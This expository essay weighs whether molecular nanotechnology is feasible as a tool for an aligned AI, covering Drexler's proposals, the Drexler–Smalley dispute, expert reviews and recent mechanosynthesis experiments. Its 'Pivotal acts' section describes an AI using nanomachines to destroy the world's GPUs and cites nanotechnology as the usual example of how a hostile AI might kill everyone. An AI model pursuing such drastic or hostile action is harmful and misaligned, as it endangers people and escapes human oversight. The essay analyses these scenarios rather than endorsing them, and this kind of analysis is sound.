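# Molecular nanotechnology as a tool for an aligned AI: is it feasible?

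## What molecular nanotechnology is, and why plans for AI refer to it

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed technology in which machines about the size of large molecules would build things by placing reactive molecules in positions set by a program. K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, developed the proposal between 1981 and 1992, but nobody has built such a machine. He expected the machines to make fibres more than fifty times as strong as the same weight of aluminium, computers the size of a bacterium, and more machines like themselves.

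The proposal has also drawn interest from people who worry about superhuman AI, meaning AI better than the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work. Some of their plans for surviving its arrival assume that an aligned AI, one that reliably does what its legitimate users intend, could design molecular machines and get them built quickly. That assumption depends on several claims about chemistry, engineering and time, and it is possible to accept some of them and reject others.

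### Mixing molecules and positioning them

A nanometre is a billionth of a metre. The International Institute for Nanotechnology at Northwestern University puts atoms at 0.1 to 0.5 nanometres across and a strand of DNA at about 2.5. A sheet of paper is about 100,000 nanometres thick, according to the University of Rochester's *What is Nanotechnology?*, so about 300,000 gold atoms in a row would span its thickness.

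The relevant bonds are covalent bonds, in which neighbouring atoms share electrons. They are short (about 0.15 nanometres between two carbon atoms in diamond), strong, and directional, so they hold atoms at definite angles. A solid with covalent bonds running through it in three dimensions is very stiff. Most designs for molecular machines use diamondoid, the field's term for diamond and similarly stiff covalent materials.

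Chemists routinely make and break covalent bonds, but they can rarely choose which individual bonds. Ordinary synthesis relies on thermal agitation to bring molecules together in the right orientation and with enough energy to react (Drexler 1981, *Molecular engineering*). The chemist chooses the ingredients, temperature and catalyst, but the collisions are random. This works well when a molecule has one reactive site or when its sites differ chemically, but badly when the aim is to replace one particular hydrogen atom among a hundred on the surface of a lumpy molecule.

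Chemists can get around the problem by building chains. A gene synthesis machine anchors one end of a DNA strand to a solid surface, adds a single building block, washes away the leftovers, prepares the new end and adds the next block. Each strand has only one open site, so the next block can attach only there. The method makes chains rather than solid objects, and the chance of an error grows with the chain's length.

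Drexler's alternative is mechanosynthesis, which makes or breaks chosen chemical bonds by holding the reacting parts and mechanically moving them into position. A tool carrying a reactive group approaches a chosen spot on the workpiece, and a bond forms there because the machine has brought those two parts together and kept others away. The tool may add atoms (donation) or remove them (abstraction). It then withdraws, recharges and returns for the next step. *What is a Nanofactory?*, from the Nanofactory Collaboration, a loose network of researchers pursuing the idea, describes this cycle as usually taking place in an ultra-high vacuum, with the tool holding the transferred atoms throughout to prevent side reactions.

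Living cells offer a partial precedent in the ribosome, a molecular machine that reads a strand of RNA and joins amino acids in the order the strand specifies. The ribosome is programmable, and it shows that molecular machinery can follow instructions at room temperature despite constant jostling. But it works in water, uses one family of building blocks, and adds them only to the end of a chain, so it is much weaker evidence for a machine that adds carbon atoms anywhere on the face of a rigid solid.

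### From Feynman to *Nanosystems*

Histories of molecular nanotechnology usually begin with a talk that the physicist Richard Feynman gave at the California Institute of Technology in December 1959, published as *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (1960). Feynman asked what would happen if people could arrange atoms one by one as they liked, "within reason". The arrangement would have to be chemically stable, but he saw nothing in the principles of physics that ruled the idea out.

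Feynman suggested starting with ordinary machinery. An operator would use remote-controlled hands to make a set of hands at a quarter of the size, use those to make a set at a sixteenth of the original size, and so on, making ten copies at each stage. Feynman called this a very long and very difficult program. He also noticed that parts would behave differently at very small scales, where molecular attraction would make them stick together, so that a nut unscrewed from its bolt would not fall off.

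Drexler's 1981 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* proposed starting with proteins instead. Cells already contain struts, motors, bearings and production lines with atomic detail, most of them made of protein. Engineers would design new proteins and combine them into machines that hold and join molecules. Those machines would then build a second generation of machines from compact covalent solids, which would no longer need water or mild temperatures.

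The obvious obstacle in 1981 was that nobody could predict how a natural protein folds into its shape. Drexler replied that an engineer doesn't need to. A protein of 1,000 amino acids can have any of about 10^1300 sequences, and a designer needs only a few that fold predictably. He argued that anyone who denied the scheme would have to hold that protein design would stay out of reach indefinitely, that proteins cannot make up complex machines, or that protein machines cannot build the second generation. His reply about folding was good, but the step from protein machines to covalent solids had less support, because no cell does anything like it. Drexler later pointed out that no cell makes diamond fibre. He acknowledged that he was arguing by analogy with existing systems, and he warned against underestimating the time and effort involved.

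Drexler's 1986 book for general readers, *Engines of Creation* (reissued in 2023 as *Engines of Creation 2.0*), presents the best-known version of the idea. It says that all existing technology handles atoms "in unruly herds", whereas molecular assemblers, programmable devices that build structures by mechanosynthesis, would bond atoms a few at a time in virtually any stable pattern. They could also build more assemblers. Drexler expected the technology to spread worldwide within ten to fifty years, or by 2036 at the latest.

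Six years later, Drexler (1992) made the technical case in *Nanosystems*, which analysed how molecular manufacturing might work as engineering and estimated its precision, speed and energy use. He later adopted the name atomically precise manufacturing for the factory version of the idea, which would make products, including large ones, with every atom in its specified place. Progress towards either version has been slow. *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures*, a 2026 review, finds little success in building the rigid working machines Drexler envisaged, whereas biological nanomachines are everywhere.

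### Four things that share a name

Most of what people call nanotechnology does not involve assemblers. The National Nanotechnology Initiative's *About Nanotechnology*, the US government's description of the field, covers the understanding and control of matter between roughly 1 and 100 nanometres. That includes fine particles, thin films, carbon nanotubes and the scanning tunnelling microscope, which uses a tiny electric current to image a surface atom by atom and can also move single atoms. IBM researchers once used such microscopes to spell the company's name in atoms. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that looked into the subject and interviewed Drexler and several sceptics, does not count any of these as atomically precise manufacturing, because none of them allows programmable manufacture of large objects. It noted that the US government had budgeted more than $1.5 billion for nanotechnology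 in 2015 but had no focused programme aimed at atomically precise manufacturing. Commercial success in ordinary nanotechnology is therefore poor evidence that atomically precise manufacturing is coming.

The free-moving assembler became the lasting image of molecular nanotechnology. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a book-length survey of machines that copy themselves, quotes Drexler's description of it as a box with a stubby robot arm a hundred atoms long, a device behind it that reads a tape of instructions, and conveyors that bring up molecules. Chemists have since used the word "assembler" for much simpler things, as the title of *A molecular assembler that produces polymers* (2020) suggests.

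*Engines of Creation* (1986) introduced these devices under the heading "Universal Assemblers", but it also says that they could not build everything that could exist. Many readers still took the phrase to mean a machine able to make anything at all. Drexler has rejected this reading, telling Open Philanthropy that atomically precise manufacturing "does not include the concept of a 'universal assembler'". Some well-known objections, including some from the chemist Richard Smalley, are weaker if the machine has to make only a limited range of things. But anyone whose plan relies on such a machine then has to show that the particular device they need falls within that range, as well as that assemblers are possible.

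Unlike a mobile assembler, a nanofactory is a fixed system of many molecular machines that makes larger products. The Nanofactory Collaboration imagines one that fits on a desktop and is supplied with electric power, cooling, and natural gas, propane or acetylene. Its machines would not have to swim, navigate or find their own materials and fuel. Some would make parts and pass them to others for assembly, much as in a car plant. A nanofactory might make the parts of another nanofactory, but only while somebody supplied it with feedstock, power and instructions. Drexler is more certain of his analysis of nanofactories than of his analysis of mobile assemblers.

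The last case is a self-replicating machine loose in the environment, popularly feared as "grey goo". Such a machine would have to gather its own materials and energy outdoors while carrying everything it needed to copy itself. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that this could not happen by accident, only by deliberate design. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) also argued that non-replicating systems are a simpler and more efficient way to do molecular manufacturing.

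### Pivotal acts

Plans for AI refer to molecular nanotechnology in connection with a pivotal act, a single large action meant to end the period in which someone could build a catastrophically unsafe AI. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, defines the term differently, as an action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. It adds that since about late 2021 researchers have reserved the term for good events that decisively change the situation.

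Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that once one group can build an AI able to destroy the world, several others will be able to do so within a couple of years, so a group that builds a safe system and does nothing dramatic with it has only postponed the danger. He concluded that the safe system must perform a "pivotal act", something powerful enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one, and that no weak and obviously harmless action would suffice. His usual example is to "burn all GPUs", that is, to have nanomachines destroy the chips on which AI systems run. He does not recommend this, but offers it as a mild overestimate of how much power a pivotal act would need.

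Yudkowsky says he uses nanotechnology as an example because detailed analysis already exists of what it could do at a minimum, and that minimum is enough for his argument. He also thinks an AI could begin with very little, by ordering biological molecules from commercial suppliers; how fast it could go from there is a separate dispute. Arbital describes another advantage, that the work concerns molecules rather than people. One of its examples is an AI whose builders forbid it to model human minds in any detail but let it build molecular machines. Its operators have it make a device that scans human brains, and then run fifty researchers as software at 10,000 times normal speed. Those researchers could do centuries of alignment work while little time passed outside. In this example nanotechnology is a means to a further step, as it is in Arbital's list of possible pivotal acts.

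These examples require more than a working nanofactory. In the most famous one, machines hunt down chips, and Yudkowsky concedes that they would have to operate in an incredibly complicated open environment. That makes them more like the loose replicator than the desktop factory, which is the version Drexler thinks is best supported. A factory might build the machines, but somebody would still have to design them and show that they work outdoors.

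Yudkowsky also uses nanotechnology as his standard example of how a hostile AI might kill everyone. If nanotechnology proved impractical, a hostile AI could use some other weapon, but a rescue plan built around nanotechnology would fail unless the planners had prepared an alternative.

### The chain of claims

A plan of this kind needs all of the following to be true.

1. The chemistry works. Tools under mechanical control can make and break the intended bonds reliably enough to build useful solid parts.
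2. The machines run. Bearings, arms and motors made of such parts keep working in spite of heat, friction and surfaces that stick or react.
3. The machines can be multiplied. A gram of carbon holds about 5 × 10^22 atoms, and a single tool placing a million of them a second would need over a billion years to assemble it. The system must therefore help to make more of itself, with a short doubling time, the time it needs to make a second system like itself.
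4. A route leads there from present tools. Researchers speak of a hard route, through scanning-probe work on rigid solids, and a soft route, through proteins, DNA and other molecules that assemble themselves. Every stage has to be buildable with what the stage before provides.
5. An AI can find the route. Yudkowsky notes that nobody could afford a million training runs of failing to build nanotechnology, so the AI would have to succeed at a task on which it had hardly practised.
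6. It can do so in time, before a competitor builds the dangerous system that the plan is meant to forestall.
7. People can trust and direct the result. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, which sets out the case for pivotal acts and the obstacles to them, considers it very difficult to perform one safely.

Claims about bonds and bearings concern what physics permits. Whether people or machines can build a nanofactory starting from current technology is a narrower question, and whether they can do so by a deadline is narrower still. A nanofactory that first ran in 2150 would show that Drexler was right about the physics, but it would be useless to a group that had only two years.

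The plan needs all seven claims to be true, so its chance of success is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on down the list. If each claim had a 90 per cent chance once the earlier ones held, the plan would have about a 48 per cent chance. At 80 per cent each, it would have about 21 per cent. The plan's chance can never exceed the probability of its least likely claim, so if the timetable had a one in twenty chance of being right, the plan would have at most that chance, even with strong evidence that tools can place atoms.

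Arithmetic like this can also make a plan look too unlikely, because splitting one claim into three lowers the estimate if the reader forgets that the claims are connected. An AI able to find a route at all would probably find a quicker one than human researchers would. The fourth claim also needs only one of the two routes to work. How demanding each claim is depends on the device. A factory that makes better computer chips needs far less from the list than a swarm that must find and disable other people's chips across the world.

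## The Drexler–Smalley exchange and the expert reviews that followed

The best-known attack on molecular nanotechnology came from Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon atoms. He had spent a decade promoting a national research effort on nanotechnology, according to *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003), the magazine feature that printed the two men's letters. He told Drexler that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had prompted him to start working in the field. But he thought assemblers were physically impossible, and he worried that ordinary nanotechnology would lose public support because of frightening talk about them.

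Smalley disputed the first claim in the chain, that mechanically controlled tools can make and break the intended bonds. If he was right, the later claims about factories and timetables hardly matter.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley made his case in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, a short article published in *Scientific American* in September 2001. Finney (2001) copied its main passages to a mailing list in *Re: SciAm: nano and cryonics*. Smalley argued that a machine inserting one atom would also disturb the neighbouring atoms, because the electrons that hold atoms together respond to the position and identity of every atom nearby. Full control would mean controlling the neighbours too, and he imagined an extra manipulator arm for each of them. But the arms are themselves made of atoms, and they would not all fit around a reaction site only about a nanometre across. He called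 this the fat fingers problem.

The sticky fingers problem is that the atoms at the end of the arm would bond to the atom they carried, so the arm would often be unable to release it in the right spot. Smalley considered both problems fundamental and concluded that mechanical, self-replicating nanobots could not exist.

He had been making both points for years. In a 1997 interview with Pescovitz, in *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*, he put numbers on the first. An atom can move in three directions, and ten or twenty atoms usually take part in a reaction, so controlling a twenty-atom reaction means controlling 60 degrees of freedom. But in the same interview he said he thought a robot hand could do the job if it had a catalyst or an enzyme at its fingertip. This was a large concession, because a molecule chosen for its reactivity and fixed to the end of a positioning arm is close to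 what Drexler had in mind.

Drexler replied in an open letter in April 2003 that nobody had proposed the fingers Smalley was criticizing. Since 1981 he had proposed positioning reactive molecules rather than gripping atoms one at a time. Enzymes and ribosomes join molecules without holding every atom, so he argued that an assembler would not need to either. In a later letter he explained that the atoms in a molecule are already bonded to their neighbours, so a tool that holds one end of the molecule also constrains the rest.

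Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, two of the main developers of Drexler's proposal, developed the argument further in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. Many reactions have only two reactants, so an experimenter can fix one to a surface and carry the other on a single tip. Freitas and Merkle cited an experiment by Ho and Lee that had done this with a scanning tunnelling microscope. If the tip still proved too bulky for small molecules, chemists could make parts of 10 to 100 atoms by ordinary methods, and the machine would only have to join them. The ribosome works in much the same way, joining amino acids that are already made.

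The sticky fingers objection requires a different answer, and an illustration Drexler supplied for the magazine feature shows one. The tool carries a carbene, a molecule in which one carbon atom has only two of its usual four bonds, which makes it very reactive. The machine pushes the carbene into a strained alkene, a pair of double-bonded carbon atoms bent out of their preferred shape, and the carbene inserts itself without crossing an energy barrier. The tool's carbon atom is now bonded to the workpiece and double-bonded to the tool. The machine turns the tool by 90 degrees, which breaks the weaker half of the double bond, and then pulls until the other half breaks, leaving the carbon on the workpiece.

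In this scheme, stickiness depends on which bond breaks first, and a designer can try to choose molecules for which the right one does. Smalley had written that release would "often" be impossible, but even if that is true of most tools, it does not rule out the few that a designer would pick. The ribosome also shows that no general law prevents a molecular machine from releasing its product. But only an experiment could show whether a particular tool, twisted and pulled in this way, would leave its carbon behind rather than tear something out of the workpiece.

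Drexler and Smalley ended up agreeing that the fingers were impossible. Smalley was pleased that Drexler accepted this, and Drexler said that it worried nobody. Smalley then tried to extend the argument to larger building blocks, which he thought would need even more fingers because they have more atoms. He did not explain why the bonds inside a block wouldn't hold most of its atoms in place.

Drexler was partly responsible for the confusion. *Engines of Creation* described assemblers bonding atoms a few at a time, and many readers pictured a tiny hand gripping an atom. Drexler's second open letter, *Toward closure* (2003), still defended "atom-by-atom control", by which he meant control over where each atom ends up in the product. He later told Open Philanthropy that literally building atom by atom was a technically inaccurate popularisation of his idea.

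The same letter accused Smalley of changing his mind. Smalley had told the US Senate in 1999 that people would learn to build things one atom at a time, rejected the idea in 2001, and seemed to endorse it again before a presidential advisory council in March 2003. Baldan, in *Why did Smalley change his mind?*, found a 1996 lecture in which Smalley hoped to build on the "dry side", without water or living cells, with the atomic perfection that life achieves on the wet side, and was confident that people would succeed. These statements don't settle any chemistry, and a person can consistently want atomically perfect products while doubting that a robot arm could make them, but they fit awkwardly with what Smalley argued next.

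### Does precise chemistry need water?

Smalley's first letter in the exchange responded to Drexler's mention of enzymes and ribosomes. He granted that an assembler using something like them could do precise chemistry, but he asked where the enzymes would come from and how the machine would pick the right one, hold it correctly, detect when it was damaged and correct mistakes. He also wrote that enzymes work only in water, so they cannot build anything that is unstable in water. He added that life produces an enormous variety of things but never a crystal of silicon, or steel, copper, aluminium or titanium.

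Smalley therefore argued that a machine working in water could make little beyond the sort of material that living things make, while one working without water would need a kind of chemistry that had eluded chemists for centuries.

Smalley's premise that enzymes need water to work was too strong. One reader of a blog post on the exchange pointed to roughly two decades of research on enzymes in the absence of water, including the chemist Alexander Klibanov's finding that some work better without it. A committee of the US National Research Council later gave another example, the protein complex that produces oxygen in photosynthesis, which operates in a strong electric field at a boundary rather than in a watery solution. These cases help Drexler less than his supporters suggested, because cells still make the enzymes in water, a dry solvent is not a vacuum, and none of the examples provides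 a tool for a dry factory.

Smalley had also taken enzymes to be part of Drexler's design, but Drexler had mentioned them as a comparison, to show that precise chemistry does not require fingers. Drexler now said that his factories would contain no enzymes, living cells or roaming nanobots. They would use mechanosynthesis, which he also called machine-phase chemistry. Chemical groups fixed beside the reaction site would do the work that a solvent or a catalyst does in a flask, and the machine would prevent most side reactions by keeping stray molecules apart.

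On the range of materials, Drexler replied that chemists already make metals, semiconductors, diamond and nanotubes without enzymes, using reactions in solution and chemical vapour deposition, in which a gas reacts to leave a solid film. This is a good reply to the second half of Smalley's dilemma, because the dry chemistry of silicon and diamond exists. However, chemical vapour deposition does not control where reactions happen, since molecules from the gas arrive at random and react wherever they can. Drexler proposed adding positional control to this kind of chemistry, and whether that can be done is an experimental question.

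Drexler also claimed that a machine holding two reactants in the best alignment lets them collide more than a trillion times a second. He expected a factory to carry out about a million reaction steps a second at each site, which would allow about a million collisions per step. If only one collision in 100,000 led to the reaction, a step would contain ten successful collisions on average, and the chance of getting none would be about 1 in 22,000.

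But any unwanted reaction between the same two molecules also has a million chances to occur. Drexler relied on transition-state theory, the standard account of reaction rates, in which a rate falls exponentially as the energy barrier rises. If the wrong reaction has a barrier higher than the right one by an energy ΔE, and the two are otherwise alike, the wrong one happens less often by a factor of exp(−ΔE/kT), where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, kT is about 0.026 electronvolts. To keep wrong outcomes down to one in a trillion, the barriers must differ by about 0.7 electronvolts, a fifth of the energy of an ordinary carbon–carbon bond. Physics allows a gap of that size, but the gap is different for every pair of molecules. Drexler promised his speed and reliability only for "suitably chosen reactants", so the feasibility of his proposal depends almost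 entirely on whether enough of them exist.

Drexler briefly answered Smalley's practical questions about damage and errors. He called them questions of systems engineering, listed computers, conveyors and redundant parts among the solutions, and referred Smalley to *Nanosystems*. Smalley complained that Drexler had stopped discussing real chemistry and gone back to his mechanical world. Smalley had some reason to be annoyed, because he had asked for chemical reactions and received mostly principles, but he did not name any reaction in *Nanosystems* that he expected to fail.

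### Guiding a reaction along its path

In his closing letter Smalley restated the fingers argument in more abstract terms. A reaction follows a particular path through a space with one dimension for each way the atoms can move, and a robot arm can push along only a few of those dimensions. He agreed that two molecules will react if pushed together, but usually not in the way intended. Steering the reaction, he argued, takes a large, carefully shaped group of atoms around the site. That would be something very like an enzyme, which would need a liquid to work in.

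Richard Jones, a physicist then at the University of Sheffield, was also sceptical of Drexler's programme, but he thought this central argument was wrong. Jones (2004) argued in *Did Smalley deliver a killer blow to Drexlerian MNT?* that the same reasoning would make ordinary chemistry impossible. In a heated flask, the shape of the energy landscape guides molecules through sixty dimensions without anyone steering them. The starting materials sit in one valley and the products in another, with a single pass between them. Every other way out is so much higher that molecules almost never take it. Fixing one molecule to a surface and holding the other on a tool removes some of the possible motions, which should make the route easier to follow.

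Jones cited an experiment that he suspected Smalley's argument would have ruled out. Hla and colleagues had used a scanning tunnelling microscope to take two molecules of iodobenzene, each a ring of carbon atoms with an iodine atom attached, and join their rings into biphenyl. Jones noted that the work took place at 20 kelvin, about −253 °C, presumably so that the molecules would stay put. He also noted that pushing the molecules together with the microscope's tip was not enough, because the experimenters also had to change their chemical state by passing electrons in and out through the tip. The experiment therefore shows that a chosen reaction can be carried out at a chosen place without enzymes or water, but not that mechanical force made the bond.

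His argument explains why a reaction with one low pass needs no guide, but a given tool and workpiece may have several low passes, some of which lead to damage. In such cases, Drexler advised changing the conditions, the reactants or the product. Smalley answered that he had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

This part of his case has held up best, but it is a much weaker claim than impossibility. A short list can produce many different things. The ribosome, for example, makes every protein in the body from about twenty amino acids and one kind of bond. For a factory, the list has to include the steps that build a useful solid, the steps that recharge the tools afterwards and, if the factory is to make another factory, the steps that make new tools.

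Philip Moriarty, an experimental physicist at the University of Nottingham who works with scanning probes, is a critic of Drexler but also found fault with Smalley's argument. In an interview quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*, he said that Smalley had "misunderstood key aspects of mechanosynthesis" and that his objections to the physical chemistry were flawed, though Smalley had raised other important criticisms. In the same interview, Moriarty called himself a sceptic and described the idea of making large objects atom by atom out of any material as flawed.

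Moriarty's own objection is more specific than Smalley's. He thinks Drexler chose his materials cleverly in *Nanosystems*, which deals mainly with hydrogen-covered diamond surfaces, and he sees no reason to expect the same methods to work for nearly every other element. Moriarty (2005), in *Nanotechnology*, also pointed out that *Nanosystems* describes a factory's architecture but not its "low-level machine language", the detailed sequence of reactions for each material. Nobody had then carried out even the simplest step in the book, mechanically pulling a single hydrogen atom off a surface. At a public debate in Nottingham in 2005, he asked how supporters could say there were no showstoppers when nobody had done that experiment. He later obtained funding to attempt such experiments himself.

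Freitas and Merkle have a fair point about the burden of proof. A single working design would show that assemblers are possible, but to show that they are impossible, Smalley would have had to exclude every design, including those nobody has thought of yet, and he did not come close. Still, a group that wants to rely on the technology needs a working design, and Smalley's failure does not provide one. Freitas and Merkle were confident enough to suggest that the first assembler or nanofactory might arrive between 2015 and 2019.

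Some of the exchange had little to do with chemistry. Drexler warned that false reassurance would bring a backlash, and that failing to develop the technology would amount to unilateral disarmament. Smalley ended by describing a visit to about 700 school students near Houston. He had read 30 of their essays, nearly half of which took self-replicating nanobots for granted, and he said Drexler and his circle had "scared our children". He also treated Drexler's failure to supply a working strategy as a sign that Drexler secretly agreed with him, which does not follow.

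### Three reviews

In both of his printed letters, Drexler asked Smalley to support an independent scientific review. Three organisations have since looked at the question, but none checked the calculations in *Nanosystems* line by line.

The first review was a 2004 report on nanotechnology as a whole by Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering. The two academies had found nothing in peer-reviewed journals to suggest that such machines were possible, and no sign that mainstream scientists or companies wanted to develop them. Open Philanthropy later found that only two pages of the report deal with the subject, and that they cite the Drexler–Smalley letters, one paper by Drexler and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, and the opinion of the Harvard chemist George Whitesides. Those pages also seem to be about mobile assemblers, so it is unclear how far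 the criticism applies to the factories that Drexler was defending by then.

Drexler (2005), in *Engines of Distortion*, complained that the report twice misstated his views while citing publications in which he had said the opposite. The report's remark about the literature is also odd, because Drexler's open letter had listed papers in scientific journals going back to 1981, including one from 1995 in the Royal Society's own *Philosophical Transactions*. The academies were right if they meant that nobody had published experimental evidence for such machines, but their two pages and handful of references do not carry much weight as a judgement on the theory.

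The US Congress called for the second review in a law dated 3 December 2003, two days after the magazine issue with the letters. The law asked for a study of whether molecular self-assembly could feasibly manufacture materials and devices at the molecular scale. In self-assembly, molecules jostle about until they settle into a stable arrangement, as water molecules do when they freeze. This is not what Drexler proposed. But the National Research Council committee that did the study chose to consider also the broader question of whether manufacturing systems could build complex things from many components with molecular precision. It held a workshop of experts in February 2005, and its report, *A Matter of Size* (2006), devoted about four pages to Drexler's kind of manufacturing.

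The committee found self-assembly feasible for materials and fairly simple devices. For complicated products, it saw a basic obstacle: simple self-assembly cannot correct errors. If each part has a one-in-a-million chance of joining wrongly, a product with a thousand parts will come out perfect 99.9 per cent of the time, one with a million parts 37 per cent of the time, and one with five million parts less than 1 per cent of the time. Factories and living cells both get around this by sorting, purifying and restricting how parts can move. Complex products therefore need more than self-assembly, so the committee then considered machines that direct each reaction.

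The committee pictured such machines as tiny, highly jointed versions of scanning probe microscopes, or as ribosomes that build in two or three dimensions instead of along a chain. Experiments gave this idea some support. Researchers at the University of Illinois had removed chosen hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface with an electric current from a microscope tip, and an Australian group had used the method to put single phosphorus atoms at selected places in a silicon crystal. The committee stressed that this was slow and difficult. It called the step from such demonstrations to manufacturing daunting and reported that most researchers in the field thought it was too early to predict what the machines could eventually do.

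The committee named no specific flaw in the theory. It accepted that the arguments use established science, but it did not know how to judge them when so many of the underlying ideas had never been demonstrated. It compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on exploring space by rocket and to current studies of space elevators, which would depend on hypothetical carbon nanotube materials. Engineers eventually built the rockets, but nobody has built a space elevator. The committee's failure to name a flaw is only weak evidence that the theory is sound, since a four-page discussion could hardly check a technical book thoroughly.

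In the chapter's most useful criticism, the committee observed that rigid three-dimensional structures might be easy to build with the right tools, but that those tools do not exist and would themselves have to be structures of much the same kind. A calculation can show that a structure would be stable once made, but not how to make the first one. The committee therefore said that the theoretical case was not yet a research plan. It wanted researchers to define the basic experimental steps on which the long-term goal depends and to outline proof-of-principle studies that would be valuable in themselves, and it recommended funding people who could produce demonstrations linked to the theory.

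In 2015, Open Philanthropy did the third review, a quick look at whether the subject deserved more of its attention. Its investigator, Nick Beckstead, held recorded conversations with Drexler, Phoenix, Jones, Moriarty and Adam Marblestone, a scientist at MIT. He also read documents that Drexler provided and listened to three audiobooks. He did not try to assess the technical arguments himself. Open Philanthropy disclosed in the review that Beckstead had previously worked with Drexler at Oxford and that Marblestone was one of its scientific advisers.

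Beckstead found no scientific consensus on whether atomically precise manufacturing is feasible even in principle. The five generally thought some form of it was plausible. In his interview, summarised by Open Philanthropy (2014), Marblestone said that molecular manufacturing seemed compatible with the known laws of physics, though many details of Drexler's vision might turn out to be wrong. Moriarty expected it to work only for a limited range of materials, and Jones doubted that anyone could get from soft biological machines to hard ones. None of the five suggested that the letters between Drexler and Smalley had settled the matter, and Beckstead knew of no generally accepted proof or refutation.

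Five interviews cannot measure scientific opinion, especially when two of the five interviewees are leading advocates. Still, it is informative that the two most critical interviewees did not say the idea violated physics. They disagreed with Drexler about its range, the route to it and how hard the work would be.

Individuals have since written longer assessments on their own initiative. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a 2023 forum essay by a computational physicist who asked Moriarty questions, examines the fear that a hostile AI would use such machines. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, published on a personal website, reviews Drexler's book. Neither is the independent scientific review that Drexler had asked for.

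### What the 2006 committee could not predict

The National Research Council committee described its uncertainty more precisely than the other two reviews did. It named four quantities that nobody could reliably predict for manufacturing systems of this kind: the range of reaction cycles, the error rate, the speed and the thermodynamic efficiency. How perfect and complex the products could be depends on these four. Drexler had estimated them in *Nanosystems*, but the committee was unsure whether real machines would match his estimates.

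*Nanosystems* describes devices that each perform more than a million operations a second, and a system of them that builds a one-kilogram object in less than 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours). A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms. If each operation adds one atom, a factory needs about 5 × 10^15 devices working at once, each at a million operations a second, to finish in 10,000 seconds. At only a thousand operations a second, the same factory would take nearly four months.

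Efficiency matters because wasted energy heats the factory. Each electronvolt lost per atom adds about 800 watts of heat to that three-hour job, so a loss of 100 electronvolts per atom would add about 80 kilowatts. The committee thought that making large objects would be practical only with near-perfect efficiency, but the efficiency required depends on how fast the factory has to run and how well it can shed heat.

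The error rate limits the size of the parts. If a part has ten million atoms and one misplaced atom ruins it, one error in every billion operations makes about 1 per cent of the parts bad, and a factory that can detect them can throw them away. With one error in every million, almost all of them are bad. Some errors also damage the tool, which may then spoil everything it touches until the factory replaces it, so Smalley was right to ask how the machine would notice an error.

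The range of reaction cycles comes before the other three, because a reaction that does not work has no speed or efficiency to measure. Each cycle includes both forming the bond and recharging the tool. Smalley guessed that very few cycles would ever work reliably, while Drexler expected enough to work for a factory to be possible. The mechanosynthesis experiments of 2025 and 2026 bear on this disagreement more directly than anything in the letters.

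## Placing atoms by mechanical force: the method and the experiments

Between December 2025 and June 2026, CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, released three papers on mechanosynthesis. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle are among the authors. In the experiments, a microscope positioned designed molecules so that they removed atoms from chosen sites on a silicon surface or added atoms there. The experiments handled a few atoms at a time in extreme cold, but they provide measured success rates, which Drexler and Smalley did not have when they debated the method.

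### The cycle

A machine doing mechanosynthesis repeats five steps.

1. Prepare the site. Atoms on a finished surface usually have all their bonds in use, so the machine first removes something, such as a hydrogen atom. The atom underneath then has an unused bond, known as a dangling bond, and reacts readily.
2. Line up the tool. The tool is a molecule with a reactive group at its end, and the machine places that end opposite the site to within a fraction of an atom's width.
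3. Approach. The machine moves tool and workpiece together until a bond forms between them.
4. Retract. The machine pulls them apart until a bond breaks. If the break is on the tool's side, the tool has donated atoms. If it is on the workpiece's side, the tool has taken some away.
5. Inspect. The machine images the site to find out what happened.

The approach works by removing the energy barrier that keeps an atom in place. In one case, a hydrogen atom is bonded to silicon and faces a reactive carbon atom. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues calculated in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025) that the hydrogen would have about 2 electronvolts less energy on the carbon, but must cross a barrier to get there. They put this barrier at about 1.2 electronvolts when the tool is 100 picometres (a tenth of a nanometre) farther away than the point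 where the barrier disappears. The experiment ran at 4.4 kelvin, where the typical thermal energy, kT, is only about 0.0004 electronvolts, so heat would practically never carry the hydrogen across. It moves because the machine has brought the carbon close enough. Because hydrogen is very light, it can also tunnel through the barrier once it is thin enough, so in practice it moves slightly before the barrier disappears.

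Retraction is harder to design. Once a tool carrying carbon has touched the surface, the carbon is bonded to both, and pulling strains every bond along the line of pull. This is a practical case of Smalley's sticky fingers problem, and the designer needs the carbon's bond to the tool to break first.

### Earlier attempts

IBM researchers first positioned single atoms in 1990, by sliding xenon across nickel with a scanning tunnelling microscope. Xenon barely sticks to nickel, so they did not have to make or break any covalent bonds. In 2003 Oyabu and colleagues used mechanical force alone to move selected silicon atoms, which are covalently bonded to their neighbours. They used an atomic force microscope, which senses the force between a fine tip and a surface rather than the current between them. In 2017 Huff and colleagues mechanically bonded single hydrogen atoms to silicon.

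Freitas and Merkle wanted to build with carbon on diamond. The tool they studied most was a small diamond-like cage in which two germanium atoms held a pair of carbon atoms. According to Foresight Institute's *Diamond mechanosynthesis modeled on 200-atom surface*, a team that included both men spent over 100,000 hours of processor time simulating this tool above a patch of diamond, and found in 2006 that the tool left the carbon pair on the surface at room temperature and at 80 kelvin. In an earlier simulation, the placement had failed four times out of five.

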